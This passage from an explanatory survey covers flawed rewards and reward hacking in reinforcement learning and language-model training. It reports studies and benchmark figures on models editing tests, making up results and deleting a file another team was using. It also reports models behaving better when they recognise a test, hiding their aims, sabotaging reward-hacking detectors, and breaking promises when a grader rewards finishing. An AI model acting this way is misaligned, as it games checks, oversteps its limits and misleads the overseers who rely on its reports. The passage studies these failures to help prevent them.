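Training can also stop early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping sooner, and didn't lead to a better result at any given distance. It is hard to know when to stop without seeing the true reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a cautious stopping rule based on how much the proxy and the true reward might differ. The rule prevented the decline in every case, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. Stopping early also relies on the true reward rising before it falls, but a random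 player's chance of opening the faulty lock usually starts falling with the first reward.

Everitt and colleagues analyse another approach, quantilisation, in which the agent chooses at random among the options that score above some threshold instead of taking the highest-scoring one. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and the agent can stay in any state, its loss is at most about 0.06 per step. With 2 corrupt states out of 100, the limit on its loss is 0.26, compared with 0.99 for the agents that settle on one state. But the guarantee requires many good states and few corrupt ones. An agent that chose at random among the lock's scoring sequences would pick the real solution once in 131,073 attempts on average.

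### Treating the reward as evidence of intent

Designers usually write a reward with particular situations in mind, and it may mean nothing elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, therefore treat it as evidence of what the designer wanted in those situations. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to good behaviour, by the true reward, in the environment used for design. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the true reward has weights w:

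P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w · φ) / Z(w)

Here φ describes the average behaviour that the proxy produces in the design environment, β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards, and P(w) is the probability of w before seeing the proxy. Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the proxies the designer could have written, so a reward doesn't become more likely just because it gives all behaviour a high score.

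In one example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The designer writes a proxy reward and tests it on maps with only dirt and grass. The robot later meets lava, which the proxy doesn't cover. If it takes the proxy literally, it drives straight through. But a reward that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour on the test maps, so the robot should consider that reward just as likely to be the one the designer intended. If the robot then plans for the worst of the likely rewards, it goes around the lava.

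The same reasoning would help a planner on the faulty lock if it knew that the designer had tested the scoring only on people who pressed the right first button. Those tests would have given the same scores with or without the bug. Opening the lock scores 1 either way, while three wrong presses might score 0, so a cautious planner opens the lock. A learner that receives only scores couldn't make this inference, because it doesn't know how the designer tested the scoring.

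In simulations, robots using inverse reward design entered lava much less often than robots that took the proxy literally, even when they had no sensor that identified lava. Both did worse when a classifier first sorted the terrain into known types. The robots that took the proxy literally did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label some of the lava as the target. The inference in inverse reward design became harder because the designer's reward then depended on the classifier's labels, which aren't a simple weighted sum of the sensor readings.

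Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the robot has to solve planning problems to work out what the reward means, which is impractical in large environments. The true reward also has to be close to one of those the robot considers, which in their work were only weighted sums of features. And a cautious robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including things its designer would have liked, such as a pot of gold. They suggest the robot should ask the designer when it is unsure.

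## Flawed rewards in the training of language models

When a language model writes code during training, a program usually runs a set of tests on the finished code and gives a score of 1 if they all pass. The developers want code that works on every input, but the tests cover only some inputs. Code that fails on 5% of inputs still passes 20 randomly chosen tests 36% of the time.

Shortcuts aimed at the tests are a bigger problem than honest mistakes. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) sorts them into six groups. A model can copy answers from files the grader left nearby, alter the tests or the scoring code, or skip steps and make up their results. It can also exploit how the grader reads its output, write a solution that works only on the visible tests, or disrupt the grading. In one task, the model had to train a classifier and report its accuracy. The checker confirmed that the report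 contained numbers but not that they came from a working classifier, so DeepSeek-R1-Zero made up plausible ones.

Training strengthens a shortcut as much as a real solution with the same score. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a hard problem, of which 15 fail without cheating and one passes by altering the tests. GRPO gives the passing answer an advantage of +3.87, the same as it would give a correct answer in its place. As problems get harder, the only answers that pass are more likely to be shortcuts.

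Rewards can still be flawed when another model assigns them. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained an auditor model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When a judge scored each investigation separately, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. Having the judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better. The training also had to include models without hidden bad behaviour, or the auditor would have raised too many false alarms.

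Tests hidden from the model are a common defence against cheating, but they may not catch much. *EvilGenie* (Gabor et al., 2025) gave coding agents easy opportunities to cheat and compared ways of detecting it. Hidden tests improved detection very little, while a language model that judged the work was highly effective in clear cases.

### Measuring reward hacking

Thaman tested 13 models from four companies on tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Each task had an honest solution and possible shortcuts, and the instructions didn't mention cheating or monitoring. The program that graded the results ran outside the model's workspace and recomputed the answers. Separate rules flagged shortcuts in the record of the model's actions, so a run could count as both correct and cheating. Of 50 flagged runs checked by hand, 47 were clear cases of cheating.

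The harder versions of the tasks had more data, tighter limits or extra checks, but allowed the same shortcuts. The table shows how often some of the models used a shortcut.

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
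| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models cheated more on the harder tasks, although the increases for the two Claude models are too small to be reliable on their own. Successful honest solutions took a median of 23 actions on the harder tasks and 12 on the standard ones, so a shortcut saved more work. Cheating also rose sharply when models had to complete five steps in a row. The fifth step was the first that the grader checked against information the model couldn't see, so the model couldn't confirm that its honest work was good enough.

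DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero come from the same pretrained model, but R1-Zero, which learned almost entirely from automatically checked answers, cheated about 23 times as often. The gap was similar in all four groups of tasks and far too large to be due to chance. But the two models differ in everything that followed pretraining, including V3's training on worked examples, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap reinforcement learning caused. The Claude 4.5 models also had a good deal of reinforcement learning and almost never cheated, so more reinforcement learning doesn't always mean more cheating.

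Thaman then made the tasks harder to exploit by protecting the files used for grading, restricting what the model could read, checking each step and randomising intermediate results. Cheating fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The standard rates for the 13 models average only 4.6%, so the 6.5% must come from a different mix of runs. Protecting the grading process was the most effective single change and reduced cheating by 41.5%, followed by restricting file access, which reduced it by 36.9%. All the changes together reduced it by 87.7%.

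This suggests that much of the cheating is easy to prevent, at least for the shortcuts these models used. The tests covered models from 2024 and 2025, and Thaman expects more capable models to find subtler shortcuts. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies eight kinds of flaw that recur in tests for AI agents and turns them into a checklist for designers.

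In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published figures for newer models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The rates below for the GPT and Gemini 4 models come from the tracker's front page. The other figures come from Faisal and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

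| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's rates aren't comparable with Thaman's because Gray Swan uses a broader definition. It also counts reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Still, all the models in the table are recent and their rates differ greatly, so training a capable model doesn't have to produce a high rate of cheating.

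### When a model knows it is being tested

A low cheating rate in tests can also mean that a model behaves better when it is tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in an environment designed to tempt models into cheating. Adding one sentence to the instructions, which said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, reduced this to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%.

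This was a quick experiment in a single environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The sentence may also have worked as a hint that behaviour mattered, so the drop doesn't prove that the model was trying to look good. Either way, the rate measured in an obvious test can be much lower than the rate in ordinary use. If a model cheats 34% of the time when it suspects nothing and 7% when it suspects a test, it would cheat about 20% of the time on a benchmark that it recognises half the time, and 7% on one that it always recognises.

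Results also depend heavily on the test. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 have the same rate in Gray Swan's table, but on a benchmark that peralice's group is developing, Fable cheated about 10% of the time and Opus about 30%. Some of Fable's cheating was hard to spot. At first peralice thought the grader had wrongly flagged honest runs, and only later noticed that the numbers in Fable's descriptions of its solutions differed slightly from those in its code.

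According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic used tools that read the internal activity of a related model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to look for signs that it recognises tests. A judge then rated each transcript. Awareness of a test seemed to influence one of the model's choices in 43% of the audits, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic said little about whether this awareness made the choices better or worse, which a reader would need to know to correct the scores.

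### From cheating to other misbehaviour

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that reward hacking can change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks, as well as making its code worse. They taught a pretrained model about some shortcuts by training it on documents that described them. They then used reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones where the shortcuts worked.

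As expected, the model learned to cheat. At about the same time, it began to misbehave more on tests, in ways that its training had never rewarded. In about half of its answers to questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real aims behind an acceptable reply. It also cooperated with people with harmful intentions. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

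Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in similar conversations, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer who tested only its chat answers could have concluded that the problem was gone.

Three changes to training were effective:

- preventing the model from cheating in the first place
- using more varied situations in safety training
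- telling the model during training that taking shortcuts was acceptable, which is known as inoculation prompting.

With the third change, the model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. This suggests that how much cheating leads to other misbehaviour depends on what the model associates with cheating. Text on the internet associates it with dishonest people, so rewarding a model for breaking rules may make it more likely to act like such a person in general. Taking the shortcut doesn't break any rule if the instructions permit it.

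Inoculation prompting and other common remedies have left misbehaviour that appeared only in certain contexts, according to later work cited in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). The original experiment's documents and choice of environments made hacking unusually likely, so its figures don't show how much misbehaviour ordinary training causes.

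*supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes a set of 8,993 tasks for testing whether a model that learns minor cheating also cheats when the stakes are high, and its title indicates that such a model does. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

### Training with a monitor that makes mistakes

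Preventing the cheating seems the most direct of the three remedies, but developers first have to detect it. They can use a monitor, such as another language model, to flag suspicious attempts and lower the scores of those attempts. The monitor then becomes part of the reward, with errors of its own. If it always catches one kind of shortcut but never catches another, the penalty removes the first and leaves the second as the easiest way to score. Leaving flagged attempts out of training has the same weakness, because the shortcuts the monitor misses still earn full reward.

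In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, published on Anthropic's research blog in October 2026, Hu, Ward and colleagues present a different approach called GRAFT. They add a separate set of weights to the model before training. When the monitor flags an attempt, the model still learns from it, but only the extra weights change. Developers delete these weights after training, which removes much or all of the cheating.

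Flagged attempts keep their full score, so hiding a shortcut from the monitor doesn't raise the model's score. Deleting the extra weights can also remove shortcuts that the monitor never caught, probably because different shortcuts rely on much of the same computation. Once the extra weights perform that computation, the rest of the network has less need to learn it.

The experiments in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) used simple monitors and small models, with 135 million to 8 billion parameters. In a larger test, a 32-billion-parameter model learned from the recorded work of more capable models, some of which had cheated, but did not learn to cheat. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for training a leading model with reinforcement learning.

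### Does a trained agent want reward?

In a policy gradient, the reward is a number that multiplies the update. It determines how strongly training reinforces whatever led to an action, but the agent may never observe the reward or have any concept of it. Alex Turner used this point in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, to challenge the natural tendency to describe a model that cheats as wanting a high score.

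On the twenty-stage lock, for example, a trained policy consists of one probability for each stage. None of these represents the score, so the agent is not pursuing reward. If the scoring changes, it keeps acting in the way that used to earn reward.

Turner also pointed out that reward can only reinforce thoughts that an agent actually has. If an agent never thinks about its reward, training can't strengthen that kind of thinking. He therefore considered it a mistake to assume that reinforcement learning produces agents whose main goal is reward.

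Experiments on goal misgeneralisation support part of this argument. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent acts competently in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. Heading for the coin and heading right had earned the same reward during training, so the reward didn't favour either. The reward was correct, unlike the lock's scoring, which had a bug, but the agent still learned the wrong goal. It wasn't pursuing reward either, since the reward came from the coin.

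Unlike these agents, language models have been trained on text about reinforcement learning, graders and test suites. They may therefore already reason about how someone will score their work, and reinforcement learning can strengthen that reasoning. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether this happens. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect in ordinary use because a model aiming to please the grader usually behaves the same way as one aiming to do the task properly.

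Their method resembles the devaluation test for rats, but they change what the model believes about the grader instead of the value of food. They train one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents according to which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. A second copy gets documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then do the same tasks. If R₁ is how often the first copy uses the style its grader supposedly prefers, and R₂ is how often the second copy uses that same style, the measure is

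log( R₁ / (1 − R₁) ) − log( R₂ / (1 − R₂) )

A positive value means that the model favours the grader. The documents describe only what graders and users like, so the model can't simply copy an example of how AI models behave. As a check, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified which of the three a model had been trained to please, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

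They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a capabilities-only training run with no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of the other three, the results changed much less from version to version, so later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to documents about authority.

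In another test, this one of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The documents stated either that the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise if the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise if the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
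| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

By the measure above, the gap grew from 0.75 to 4.2, so believing that the grader rewarded finished tasks roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplied them by 68 late on. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to pass programming tasks by editing the tests. In one, based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, beliefs about the grader shifted the choice of coding style by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. In the other, based on Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something more general than how to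 edit them.

These results show that a language model can come to act on what it thinks will be rewarded, and that more training can strengthen this tendency. They don't refute Turner's point that reward isn't automatically an agent's goal. The test can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals.

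The evidence for an increase during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. On two of the four main sets of coding tasks, the increase was small or uncertain. vigji repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026). Højmark and colleagues warn that their method took a lot of adjustment to work reliably, so a negative result on a new model could mean that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the documents didn't change its beliefs enough.

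Reading the model's reasoning can't settle the question. In Thaman's tests, 28% of the shortcuts were not explained in the reasoning. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the instructions nor the model's text mentioned grading.

### Why some traits spread during training

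Researchers would like to predict which tendencies training will strengthen. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces trait selection decomposition for this purpose. A trait is any feature of a model's behaviour that can become more or less common, such as editing tests or thinking about the grader. The framework quantifies the training pressures that change how common a trait is, so that researchers can find the cause of a bad trait and compare explanations they have so far mostly argued about in words. Its developers tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines.

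A simpler formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, shows how selection can favour a trait. It isn't Apollo's own formula, and it assumes that each round of training multiplies the probability of every episode by 1 + η(R − R̄), where R is the episode's score, R̄ is the average score and η sets the size of the update. If a share p of episodes has the trait, that share changes by

η · p (1 − p) · (average score with the trait − average score without it)

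Suppose a model edits the tests in 10% of its attempts. Those attempts pass 90% of the time, and honest ones pass 40% of the time. In one round with η = 1, the share of attempts that edit the tests rises by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.045, from 10% to 14.5%.

A trait can also spread even if it doesn't increase the reward. Suppose the model thinks about the grader in 80% of the attempts in which it edits the tests and in 10% of the honest ones, or 17% overall. Even if these thoughts have no effect on the score, attempts with them pass about 64% of the time and the others about 41%, so the share of attempts with them rises from 17% to about 20%. Fixing the tests so that editing them no longer helps would remove this pressure.

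The equation leaves out the effect of shared weights in neural networks. Every episode changes weights that the model also uses in other episodes, so rewarding one behaviour can make another more common even if the two never occur together. That must have happened in MacDiarmid's experiment, because the coding environments gave the model no opportunity to sabotage safety research.

The variety of training tasks may also matter. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to study when training favours thinking about reward over habits that earn reward without it. In this model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and enough variety lets it dominate by the end even if it is very rare at the start. This is probably because a habit such as editing a particular file helps only in some tasks, while working out what the grader rewards helps in nearly all of them. If o3's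 training was longer and more varied than Olmo 3's, this might explain why the effect appeared only in o3, but nobody has tested that explanation.
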